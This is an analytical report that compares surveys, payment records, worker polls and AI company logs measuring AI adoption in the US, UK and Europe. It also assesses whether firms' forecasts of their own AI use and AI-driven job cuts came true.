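The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between 7 January and 21 April 2026, followed by 50 longer interviews with some of them. The researchers designed the sample to represent UK businesses, and they tested the questions and ran a pilot first. They asked how much firms spend on AI, how often they use it and what percentage of their staff use it. The regular BTOS questions omit these measures of depth.

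With 3,503 interviews, the margin of error on a national rate would be at most about 1.7 points either way for a simple random sample, and somewhat larger after weighting. That is precise enough for a national figure, but the margin grows to about ten points for an industry with 100 interviews. Interviewing took 15 weeks, and the results came out in October, six months after it ended. The American rate rose by about one and a half points during the interviewing period, so even a perfectly accurate British figure would be an average of a changing rate. The survey is only in its second year, so forecasters have one measured change and can't tell a trend from an unusual year.

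Telephone interviewers can ask for the right person and explain what a question means, which is an advantage over an online form. But some managers may find it harder to admit to an interviewer that they have done nothing about AI.

### Official and industry surveys on the same tests

The official surveys have much better coverage than industry surveys. The Census Bureau chooses businesses at random from a list of nearly all private employers, and readers can see which businesses are left out. BTOS is weaker only on the largest companies, because each round reaches few of them.

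The advantage of official surveys on response rates is mostly that they disclose them. A 10% response rate would be a serious weakness in any survey, but the Bureau publishes it. Official surveys are no better than industry surveys at reaching someone who knows the answer.

Governments can also have an interest in the results. The UK survey helps ministers track progress on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is meant to spread AI across the British economy, so a high adoption rate would reflect well on the department that commissioned it. The American change to "Super Intelligence" came from the White House rather than the Bureau's statisticians. There is no sign that either government has altered a result, and both publish enough about their methods for outsiders to look for problems.

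Wording changes have damaged BTOS much more as a measure of the level of AI adoption than as a measure of its growth. Ramp, which publishes a rival index, complained that official estimates had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years and that the rate "refused to budge". The level may well have been too low, but a rise from 3% to 9% more than triples the odds of AI use. In log-odds, adoption grew by about 0.5 a year from September 2023 to September 2025 under the narrow question, and at almost exactly the same pace from November 2025 to October 2026 under the wide one. If that pace continues, adoption will rise from 25.0% in November 2026 to about 35% a year later.

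## What do payments, usage records and workers' answers show?

Payment records and chatbot logs show what people did, so they don't depend on how a manager interprets a question or remembers the past fortnight. But each dataset covers only one company's customers. Surveys of workers still rely on self-reports, although workers know their own AI use better than their employers do.

### How the Ramp AI Index works

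Ramp provides businesses with corporate cards and software for paying bills. To build its index of AI adoption, Ramp extracts the text of each line from customers' receipts and invoices, then uses the seller's name and the product description to identify spending on AI models, subscriptions and API access. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it makes such a payment, whatever the amount. Ramp reports that the adoption rate has risen from 55.9% in September 2026 to 56.8%.

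The threshold for being counted as an adopter is very low. A company with 500 employees qualifies if one of them puts a $20 subscription on a company card, and it keeps qualifying as long as the subscription renews, even if nobody opens the product.

Completely unused accounts seem rare among large customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to US public companies. They had 521 observations, each covering one company in one year, and staff had sent messages in 509 of them. However, a company that bought 1,000 seats and used only 50 would still count as using its account.

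The index misses free tools, purchases made outside Ramp and employees' personal accounts. It also misses AI features built into other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). These omissions could be large. In a survey reported in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. So at least half of those using AI for work did so without a chatbot they knew their employer provided.

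### Ramp's customers and other businesses

Ramp argues that actual adoption is higher than its index shows. That is probably true of its own customers, but they aren't typical of American businesses. Ramp describes them as "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses", and most American firms are smaller than they are. Software startups make up less than 10% of Ramp's customers, and the largest groups include health care, manufacturing and construction. Among customers with venture capital backing, 80% pay for AI, according to Ramp (2026).

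When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that its customers are more likely than other businesses to adopt AI. Descriptions of the index often leave this out. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) presents the rate as a share of US businesses, and the FRED Blog wrote that "more than half of all businesses" had paid for AI.

Ramp publishes rates by size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights. No reweighted estimate seems to have been published, but a rough one is easy to make. In September the rate was 50.0% for small businesses (up to 24 employees), 62.5% for medium-sized ones (25 to 99) and 65.7% for larger ones. For these to average 55.9%, small businesses must make up between 53% and 62% of the sample. Among all US firms, 95% have fewer than 50 employees. Treating all of those as small gives:

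0.950 × 50.0 + 0.026 × 62.5 + 0.024 × 65.7 ≈ 51%

Correcting for firm size therefore removes only about five points of the 31-point gap between Ramp's rate and the Census Bureau's rate for early October. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between Ramp's customers and other firms of the same size, and from managers who don't report minor uses to the Census Bureau.

Bank records give a better idea of how unusual Ramp's customers are. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments by 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts. By December 2025, 17.7% of all these firms, and 26.1% of those with employees, had paid for an AI service at least once. Ramp reports that 46.6% of businesses on its platform paid for AI in that month alone. The odds of paying were about 2.5 times as high among Ramp's customers as among Chase customers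 with employees, even though Chase's figure includes firms that paid in any earlier month.

Converting Ramp's 55.9% to odds and dividing by 2.5 gives a rate of about 34%. This estimate is rough because Ramp's sample includes larger firms and Chase's data leave out payments from accounts at other banks. Still, the share of American employers that pay for AI is more plausibly about a third than over half.

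### Revisions and spending

Ramp's index is also less stable than its monthly updates suggest. The sample has grown from just over 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 to more than 85,000, so some of the change in the rate may come from new customers. Ramp also revises its method. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) used an improved model, which reduced the estimated fall in adoption that it had announced a month earlier.

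A larger revision in June 2026 changed which AI developer was ahead in April. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) had reported that Anthropic took the lead for the first time that month, by 34.4% to 32.3%. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* used the new method and put Anthropic at 41%, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. The revised April rates must therefore have been about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so OpenAI was still ahead. For forecasters, downloading the whole series each time is safer than piecing it together from monthly announcements, which may use different methods.

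Ramp's figure for the share of businesses using AI rose from 43.8% to 55.9% over the year to September 2026, an increase of 0.49 in log-odds. At that pace, it would take another four years to reach 90%. Ramp, which has a commercial interest because it sells software for managing AI spending, wrote in a June post that the share was "rapidly approaching 100%".

The spending figures are more informative about depth of use. In September, the median business paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, compared with $813 for the median firm in the top tenth and $9,568 for the median firm in the top hundredth. JPMorganChase says an entry-level subscription usually costs $20 to $30 a month, so the typical adopter probably pays for only some of its staff.

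### What workers report

The RPS gives the longest detailed record of American workers' use of generative AI. The share using it for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to Allen. The share dipped to 31% in November 2024, so growth looks faster to a forecaster who starts from that month.

Workers' use and business payments don't always rise together. RPS growth was strongest in the quarter to November 2025, but Kharazian reported in *Business AI adoption flatlines* that Ramp's index was flat at about 45% that month. The index then made its largest monthly gain since April. Workers can start using a chatbot before their employer pays for one, or even if it never does, so a flat month in the payment records is weak evidence that use has stalled.

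The main doubt about the RPS is its opt-in sample, whose members receive about $1.65 to $2.75 per completed survey. The economists who run it compared its results with government surveys. According to the St. Louis Fed paper on AI and job tasks, the RPS closely matches official figures on hours, earnings, job tenure and working from home, none of which were used to select the sample. Its estimate of ChatGPT use also agreed with a 2024 survey that drew people at random from postal addresses, which makes a large bias towards chatbot users less likely, at least for that year.

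The same paper uses four survey rounds up to May 2026 to show that workers have taken up generative AI unevenly. In four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%. No task exceeds 70%, so even people doing very similar work differ in whether they use AI.

Gallup surveys employees through a panel that it recruits by random sampling. Its August 2025 survey had 23,068 respondents. The table combines results from *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026).

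| Share of US employees who use AI at work | Second quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 40% | 45% | 52% |
| A few times a week or more | 19% | 23% | 30% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 15% |

Over the year, the share using AI at all rose by about 0.5 in log-odds, and the share using it daily rose by about 0.7. A forecaster who tracked only overall use would therefore have underestimated how fast daily use was spreading.

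Gallup also asks employees about their employers' use of AI, which gives another check on the business surveys. In the second quarter of 2026, 47% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools to improve productivity, efficiency or quality, and a fifth weren't sure. Even if every unsure employee worked for an organisation that used AI, the total would be 67%. Executives' answers to the SBU about half a year earlier had implied a rate of 78%, while the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate was 32%. Gallup's wording may exclude experiments and minor uses, and employees may not know about AI in other departments, so 47% probably understates the share whose organisations use AI at all.

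Survey estimates of daily use differ even more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily professional use rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November. The RPS figure for November was 12%, and Gallup's for August was 10%. NORC and Gallup both recruit their panels at random, so opt-in bias can't explain the gap between them. Differences in the questions are a more likely cause.

Another way to measure the depth of AI use is to ask workers whether it has taken over tasks they used to give to other people. The research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 adults in March 2026 and 1,747 in July, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by postal address. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026) reports the answers of the 1,106 people in the July sample who had jobs. A fifth said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they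 or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1%. This question measures changes in work more directly than a count of users does, though it relies on workers' judgement of who would otherwise have done the task.

In October, Epoch AI and Ipsos began asking the same core questions every month. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that several of these questions had changed since July. The survey now asks about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and its highest frequency category is "5 or more days". The new series should become useful for measuring growth, but differences from the March and July results may partly reflect the new wording. The survey also lists a made-up AI service, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it.

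Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) put weekly use alone at 65% in May, up from 52% in February. That three-month rise, about 0.54 in log-odds, is larger than the one-year rise in Gallup's measure of any use at work. SSRS sells these data by subscription, and a forecaster should wait for another survey to show a similar jump before relying on this one.

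### Workers and firms in Europe

European data allow a closer comparison of workers' and firms' answers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, for which interviewers visited about 36,600 randomly selected workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. They asked whether people used AI at work that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. Twelve per cent said yes overall, with national shares from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

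Henseke compared these answers with Eurostat's business survey for 303 combinations of country and industry. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two sets of rates rose and fell together exactly. Workers and firms therefore largely agreed on where AI use was common. But about a quarter of the variation in one measure is unexplained by the other, so workers' answers aren't a reliable way to fill in the rate for one industry in one country.

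The overall levels were also close. Among employees at EU organisations comparable to those in Eurostat's survey, 13.8% used AI, compared with 13.5% of the firms Eurostat surveyed. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because a firm counts as using AI even if few of its staff do, and workers can use a chatbot at a firm that reports no AI use.

Other surveys of European workers gave very different results. In a telephone survey in 2024 and 2025, 30% of EU workers said they had used "AI-powered tools" in the previous 12 months. Eurostat's household survey implied that about 15% of all people aged 16 to 74, including those without jobs, used generative AI for work in 2025.

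Answers to Eurostat's broad question match what workers report, which supports the St. Louis Fed's view that the gap in reported AI use between American workers and firms is mostly due to measurement. But the match dates from 2024, when few people used AI at work. It may not have lasted, since workers can take up chatbots much faster than firms make formal decisions about them.

### What AI companies' records show

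AI developers can measure depth of use directly from their logs of what customers do. Chatterji and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. If June's output is 1, total output rose by about 6 and existing customers supplied about 3 of that, so about half the growth came from organisations that an adoption rate would already have counted.

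Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones. Industry surveys mostly question senior people, who may not see how much their junior staff use AI.

The logs exclude personal accounts, other subscription plans and companies that use another developer's products. Output is also an imperfect measure of use, because longer answers raise the total even if people ask no more questions. OpenAI also chooses what to disclose. The study reports total output only relative to June 2025, and it uses a random sample of public-company accounts to protect commercially sensitive information, so outsiders can't work out how many organisations are customers or how much each one uses.

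Anthropic publishes similar information about its own products. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that businesses using its API mostly did work typical of the information sector, such as software. That sector also leads in the business surveys, but Anthropic is especially popular with programmers, so its logs probably exaggerate the lead. Chatterji and colleagues note that researchers have also used Microsoft 365 Copilot records to show how the mix of tasks differs between occupations and industries.

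Revenue covers all of a developer's paying customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that sales at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025. But revenue is a poor measure of how many firms use AI, since two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's sales that year. It can also understate growth in use when prices fall. Among businesses that use Ramp's software for tracking AI costs, spending on tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) rose 8.9% over the four weeks to late October 2026, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%.

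Company filings give a stricter measure of how deeply companies use AI. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score large American companies from 1 to 5, based on the passages about AI in their annual reports. In 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into their business, and another 10% used it in production and expected financial results. By comparison, 54% of McKinsey's respondents at large organisations reported scaling AI in 2026. US law prohibits materially false statements in these filings, which discourages exaggeration. But companies can leave out uses that they don't think matter to investors, so the 21% total may be too low.

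### Comparing answers with records

The St. Louis Fed paper compares workers' survey answers about how they use AI with usage logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. It sorts both into the standard job tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 in the share of AI use that went to each task, so the logs differed from one another as much as from the survey.

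The researchers attribute much of this to the way software classifies conversations. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to improve a contract is drafting a legal document, but the software usually doesn't know the person's occupation and may record the task as editing. The software classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have jobs for which O*NET lists that task. Logs are therefore more reliable for measuring broad activities such as writing than for estimating which occupations use AI.

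Chase, JPMorganChase's retail bank, has compared survey answers with card payments. In its *Small Business Pulse* (2026), 83% of about 700 small-business owners said in July that they used AI, including features built into other software, and 44% said they used it daily. That month, about 16% of Chase's small-business customers paid for an AI tool with a Chase business credit card, and most of them spent no more than $50.

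If the owners surveyed were similar to Chase customers, about four-fifths of those who said they used AI paid nothing for it on a Chase card. They may have used free tools, paid another way or counted AI features in software they already had. But the survey also included people who don't bank with Chase, so some of the gap between reported use and card payments may come from differences between the two groups.

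Both comparisons are between separate groups, so they can't show whether people exaggerate their use or forget some of it. A study could test this by matching people's answers to records of their own use.

### Trends across the sources

The sources agree much more closely on how fast adoption is growing than on its level. Over the most recent year available, adoption rose by 0.49 in log-odds in both Ramp's payment records and Gallup's survey. It rose by 0.42 in the RPS in the year to November 2025, and has risen by about 0.5 a year in the Census Bureau's series.

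Ramp's figure is especially useful because a greater willingness to admit using AI wouldn't raise payments. Ramp's changing customer base and the decline in Jonathan Hartley and colleagues' survey of workers both weaken this evidence a little. But unrelated errors are unlikely to have produced such similar growth in payments and in surveys.

The intensity of AI use is also growing faster than the number of users. In Gallup's surveys, the share of workers who use AI daily grew faster than the share who use it at all, and existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers nearly quadrupled their output in nine months. The median business paying for AI on Ramp spent $11.38 per employee per month in the figures published in June 2026 and $15.70 in those published in September.

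The same industries also lead across the sources. In Ramp's September figures, the odds of paying for AI were about eight times as high in the information sector as in accommodation and food. In the Census Bureau's results for the end of 2025, the odds of using AI were about seven times as high. Gallup found in August 2026 that 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services used AI daily. No other industry exceeded 17%.

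The table lists what each source can tell a forecaster and its main blind spot.

| Source | Population | What it observes | Latest figure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | Any payment for AI in a month | 55.9%, September 2026 | Businesses unlike Ramp's customers |
| Chase | Small businesses with Chase cards | Card payments for AI in a month | about 16%, July 2026 | Free tools and other ways of paying |
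| RPS | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Workers' own use of generative AI | 41%, with 12% daily, November 2025 | People who don't join online panels |
| Kemp (Gallup) | US employees | Employees' own use of AI | 52%, with 15% daily, second quarter of 2026 | AI that employees don't recognise |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | US adults with jobs | AI doing tasks once given to other people | one in five, July 2026 | How much of the person's work is affected |
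| Henseke | Workers in 35 European countries | Workers' own use of AI | 12%, 2024 | How often they use it |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Amount of text produced | up sevenfold, June 2025 to March 2026 | Everyone who isn't a customer |
| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 companies | AI use described in annual reports | 21% in production or deeply integrated, 2025 | Uses that companies don't report |
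| Anthropic's accounts | Anthropic's paying customers | Revenue | nearly $4.6 billion, 2025 | How many firms or people use AI |

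## Have firms' predictions about their own use of AI come true?

In BTOS, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. McKinsey and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask companies how they expect AI to change their workforces. All three surveys have run long enough for forecasters to compare the predictions with what respondents later reported.

### What an honest answer can predict

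People who say they will do something and then don't haven't necessarily answered badly. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much a yes-or-no answer can reveal in the best case, when respondents know their true chance of acting and report it honestly. They say yes if the chance is above a half and no if it is below. At least half of those who say yes will therefore act, and at most half of those who say no. If a share *q* says yes, the share who act must satisfy:

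*q*/2 ≤ share who act ≤ *q*/2 + 1/2

This range is always 50 percentage points wide. In Manski's extreme example, everyone has a 51% chance of acting, so everyone says yes. Only 51% then act, even though nobody made a mistake in answering.

In the winter of 2025–26, 22% of American firms expected to use AI within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Under Manski's formula, if firms answered honestly, that figure is consistent with anywhere from 11% to 61% of them later using AI, a range that covers almost any plausible outcome.

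Some real survey results fall outside even this range. Manski used a survey that asked young Americans in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing a year later. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, but only 16% of those who expected to take vocational courses did. If their answers had been honest and well informed, at least half would have done so. The formula assumes that no single surprise affects everyone at once, which is risky for AI because a much better model or a recession would change many firms' plans together.

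Manski recommends asking respondents for a percentage chance, because the average of honest probabilities forecasts the share who will act. BTOS respondents can only answer yes, no or "do not know". Malik (2025) found in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* that about 20% of firms didn't know their plans, while the share planning to use AI rose from 6% to 11% between September 2023 and April 2025. Undecided firms therefore outnumbered those planning to use AI, and if a few of them adopted it, they could offset firms that had planned to but didn't.

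Many of the firms that expect to use AI already use it, so the published totals don't show how many non-users started using it as they had expected. The Bureau could find out by matching each firm's expectation with that firm's later answers.

### Six-month forecasts of AI use

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), Highfill and Samuels compared the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations, a pattern they call a learning curve. According to TechInformed, more than a fifth of businesses said late in 2025 that they would be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026. The average error was within 2 percentage points, according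 to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but accuracy varied greatly by industry.

The early overestimate was large relative to the number of users. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Firms appear even more optimistic in the Census Bureau's first published figures. That autumn, 3.9% of firms used AI and 6.5% planned to within six months, an increase of two-thirds. The rate was 4.6% at the start of 2024, according to Goldschlag, and 5.7% in September, so it was probably about 5% at the end of those six months. In both sets of figures, adoption grew about half as much as firms had expected, or less.

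The Bureau's change of wording in November 2025 makes some later forecasts impossible to check. At the end of the old series, about 14% of firms planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months, according to the Federal Reserve. Six months later, the Bureau was asking about use in any business function, and about 19% of firms reported using AI. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that firms had greatly underestimated their future use. The change may explain part of the period in which adoption seemed to exceed expectations, because figures from early 2025, before the change, show that firms' forecasts were roughly accurate.

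Some of the variation between industries may be noise. Goldschlag calculates that in November 2025, firms in professional services and in finance expected AI use to rise by about 3 percentage points over six months. TechInformed reports that both industries underestimated the growth that followed, but the U.S. Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in finance between December and early May. Goldschlag's estimates of current and expected use in a single industry both have standard errors of 1 to 3 points. If both standard errors are 2 points, a perfect forecast would typically appear to miss by nearly 3 points.

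Measuring errors in percentage points also makes firms' predictions look more accurate in industries that use little AI. In Malik's data, an average of 1.4% of construction firms used AI and 2.6% intended to. The gap is only 1.2 percentage points, but the planned rate is nearly double the actual one.

### Firms against two simple rules

A forecast that misses by 2 points is unimpressive if the rate hardly changes. *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* (Poleg) fits two straight lines to the old Census series and finds that AI use rose by 1.2 points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year after that. A forecast of no change over the next six months would therefore have missed by about 0.6 points in the first period and 2.2 points in the second.

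The table compares firms' expectations with two simple rules. One assumes no change, so its forecast is the current rate in the second column. The other assumes that the log-odds of AI use keep rising at their earlier pace. For the 2025 forecasts, that pace is 0.45 a year, the rise in the year to September 2024. For the last two forecasts, it is 0.5 a year, the average over the two years to September 2025. Rates marked "about" are rounded or estimated from nearby months.

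| When firms answered | AI use at the time | Firms' expectation | Trend forecast | Later AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.9% | 6.5% | no earlier data | about 5%, spring 2024 |
| Early 2025 | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% | about 9%, end of June 2025 |
| April 2025 | about 7% | about 11% | about 9% | about 10%, September 2025 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 17.9% | 22% | 21.5% | 20.8%, May to July 2026 |
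| April 2026 | 19.8% | about 22% | 23.7% | 24.6%, early October 2026 |

The expectation and outcome for early 2025 come from the Federal Reserve (2026). The expectation for April 2026 comes from a poster by the Census economists who wrote *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

In the first test, a forecast of no change was slightly more accurate than the firms' predictions. Since 2025, the firms have been more accurate every time, missing by about 1.2 points on average, compared with 3.2 for the no-change forecast. But extending the past trend was at least as accurate as the firms' predictions, with an average miss of about 0.7 points. Four forecasts, two of which overlap, are too few to show that extending the trend is better. They do suggest that firms' expectations add little for a forecaster who already has the past adoption rates.

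The newest result also casts doubt on whether firms are getting better at predicting their AI use. Firms expected about 22% to be using AI by autumn 2026, but the rate reached 24.6% in early October, before the "Super Intelligence" wording was introduced. That is the firms' largest miss in the table, though some of it may be due to the new sample of businesses that the Bureau introduced in July. BEA had already warned that confirming an improvement would take a longer series.

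Past errors are a poor guide to correcting the next forecast because the error has changed direction. Firms overestimated their AI use by 1.2 points in the winter. Subtracting that from their April expectation would have produced 20.8%, which is further from the outcome than the expectation itself.

The expected rate should also slightly exceed the rate of use reported later, even if every firm predicts perfectly. A firm that plans to use AI once in the next six months can truthfully say yes, but it will count as a user only if that use falls within the two weeks covered by the later question.

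Firms' expectations would be more useful for forecasting if they showed when a trend was about to change. Goldschlag believes this happened once, when the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024 but actual use stayed on its earlier trend until the beginning of 2025. Poleg's model, however, dates the acceleration in actual use to August 2024 too, which would mean that expectations and use turned at the same time. Malik's finding that use was only just above 7% in April 2025 fits Goldschlag's later date somewhat better, and Poleg calls his own date exploratory. Even if Goldschlag is right, a single turning point can't establish that expectations lead adoption.

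### Job cuts that mostly didn't happen

Companies have been much worse at predicting how AI would affect their workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total number of employees over the next year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in 2026, only 14% said it had contributed to a reduction. The share reporting cuts was also lower than the share predicting them in every business function McKinsey asked about.

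Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 repeat respondents, so a change in who answered doesn't explain the shortfall. However, they don't report how many of the people who predicted cuts later reported them, so some of the 14% may come from companies that hadn't expected any.

Respondents overestimated growth as well as cuts, so pessimism about jobs can't fully explain their errors. In 2025, 13% expected AI to increase their workforce, and 8% later reported an increase. Altogether, 45% expected an increase or a decrease, and 22% reported one. Respondents seem to have expected AI to change their organisations faster than it did.

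Ordinary uncertainty could explain the error only if nearly everyone who predicted cuts had thought them barely more likely than not. By Manski's formula, if 32% honestly thought cuts more likely than not, at least 16% should have reported them, slightly more than the 14% who did. That difference is within sampling error, and the formula applies only loosely because McKinsey offered several sizes of increase and decrease rather than a yes-or-no choice.

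The reported figure is also imperfect, because respondents must judge whether AI caused a reduction. A company might overlook AI's role if it only left vacancies unfilled, or it might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

None of this has made respondents more cautious. In 2026, 39% expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year.

### The New York Fed's surveys

The New York Fed asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August and publishes the results on its blog, Liberty Street Economics. The table shows what service firms expected for the next six months and what they reported a year later about the previous six months. The figures come from the blog posts *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The first row gives shares of all service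 firms, and the other rows give shares of those using AI or planning to use it.

| | Expected, August 2024 | Reported, August 2025 | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 32% | 40% | 44% | 61% |
| Retraining workers because of AI | 53% | just over a third | nearly half | just over a third |
| Hiring more workers because of AI | 19% | 11% | 10 to 15% | 13% |
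| Hiring fewer workers because of AI | not asked | 12% | nearly a quarter | 15% |
| Laying off workers because of AI | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |

Among service firms, layoffs fell furthest short of expectations. Manufacturers predicted no layoffs in either year and reported none, but they overestimated retraining more than service firms did. In 2024, 47% of manufacturers planning to use AI expected to retrain workers, but a year later 14% of those using it had done so.

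The forecasts and the later survey answers cover different months. A forecast made in August 2024 covered the months to February 2025, but the next survey asked about February to August 2025, so the New York Fed would have missed a layoff in October 2024. This could explain the whole gap only if firms carried out most of their planned layoffs in the unobserved half of each year, which seems unlikely two years in a row.

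For AI use, the mismatch makes firms look more cautious than they were. In August 2024, 25% of service firms used AI. If the log-odds then rose steadily over the year, use would have been about 32% six months later, which matches what firms had expected. The same calculation for the following year gives about 50% after six months, compared with the 44% firms had expected. The New York Fed's firms therefore made a good forecast and then an underestimate, much like the BTOS respondents. The 2024 comparison is less certain because the survey question changed from AI that helped to produce goods or services in 2024 to AI in business processes in 2025.

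### Why companies adopted AI, and what followed

Highfill and Samuels also tested longer-term expectations. In the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, early adopters gave their reasons for using AI between 2016 and 2018. The two economists compared these reasons with later official data on each industry's production.

According to TechInformed, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount in industries where more adopters wanted to automate workers' tasks. Those industries did use more capital and buy fewer services from other companies. Productivity later grew faster in industries where adopters had wanted to expand their range of goods or services, which was the clearest match between motive and outcome.

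Industry-wide figures are weak evidence about whether individual companies achieved their aims. Only about 3% of firms used AI in 2018, so even if all of them succeeded, the effect might be too small to see in the figures for a whole industry. Highfill and Samuels acknowledge that the data are too coarse to isolate AI's effects.

### What finance chiefs forecast well

Executives can forecast some things accurately. *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares finance chiefs' year-ahead forecasts of growth in revenue, prices, wages and unit costs with what the same companies later reported. The data come from The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. For each measure, averaging the answers within 14 industries in each year from 2022 to 2025 produced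 56 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. On average, the forecasts were close to the outcomes.

They also compared the executives' revenue forecasts with sales across the US economy. The forecasts missed the strong recovery from the pandemic in 2021 but were reasonably accurate from 2022 to 2025. The 2021 recovery is an example of a surprise common to all firms, which Manski's formula rules out.

Baslandze and colleagues treat this record as support for the same executives' expectations about AI. It shows that the panel takes forecasting seriously and does not generally exaggerate. But the test included no AI forecasts, and finance chiefs have years of experience with prices and wages but little with how AI affects their companies. Averaging within industries also lets individual companies' errors cancel out.

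The panel's forecast of AI investment in 2026 can soon be checked. Fifty-nine per cent of the companies invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. That would be a rise of about 1.4 in log-odds in one year, nearly three times the recent pace in Ramp's payment records or Gallup's survey of workers. Part of the rise may come from measuring investment differently in the two years. Executives said whether they had invested in 2025, but for 2026 the researchers counted any company that expected to spend more than zero, even if it planned to buy only one cheap subscription. The comparison could therefore overstate the change from 2025 even if the companies predicted their 2026 spending perfectly.

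### Mobile phones in the 1990s

Researchers have also compared stated plans with later behaviour for an earlier technology, mobile phone service. Between 1993 and 1996, a company asked Americans in its target market how likely they were to subscribe in the next two, three, six or twelve months, then contacted them later to find out whether they had. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, used the results, along with three data sets on car purchases, to test four ways of forecasting sales from intentions.

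All four methods were more accurate than an extrapolation of past sales, for both phones and cars. An equal-weighted combination of the four did better still, with errors about a third lower than the extrapolation's. Armstrong and colleagues had expected phones to be harder to forecast, because people plan a subscription less carefully than a car purchase and opinions of a new technology can change quickly.

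The success with phones is a reason not to dismiss firms' AI plans just because extrapolating a trend has been as accurate so far. But the evidence from other products is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1997 study of cars and houses in which extrapolation was more accurate than buying intentions. In *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*, Bemmaor (1995) calculated upper and lower limits for the share of people who would buy. The actual shares were consistent with his limits in several data sets, but a range is less useful than a single figure to someone choosing between forecasts.

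The phone survey also included consumers, who could subscribe without anyone's approval. In a company, the person answering may not control the decision, and staff may start using a chatbot regardless of what managers plan.

### Plans and guesses

Armstrong and colleagues list conditions under which intentions predict behavior well, including that the respondent has a plan, can carry it out, and is unlikely to change it in response to new information. Plans to use AI in the next six months often meet these conditions. Many of the firms that expect to use AI already do, and others need only open a free account. So firms' forecasts of their near-term use have been good, usually within a percentage point or two since 2025, though hardly more accurate than extending the past trend.

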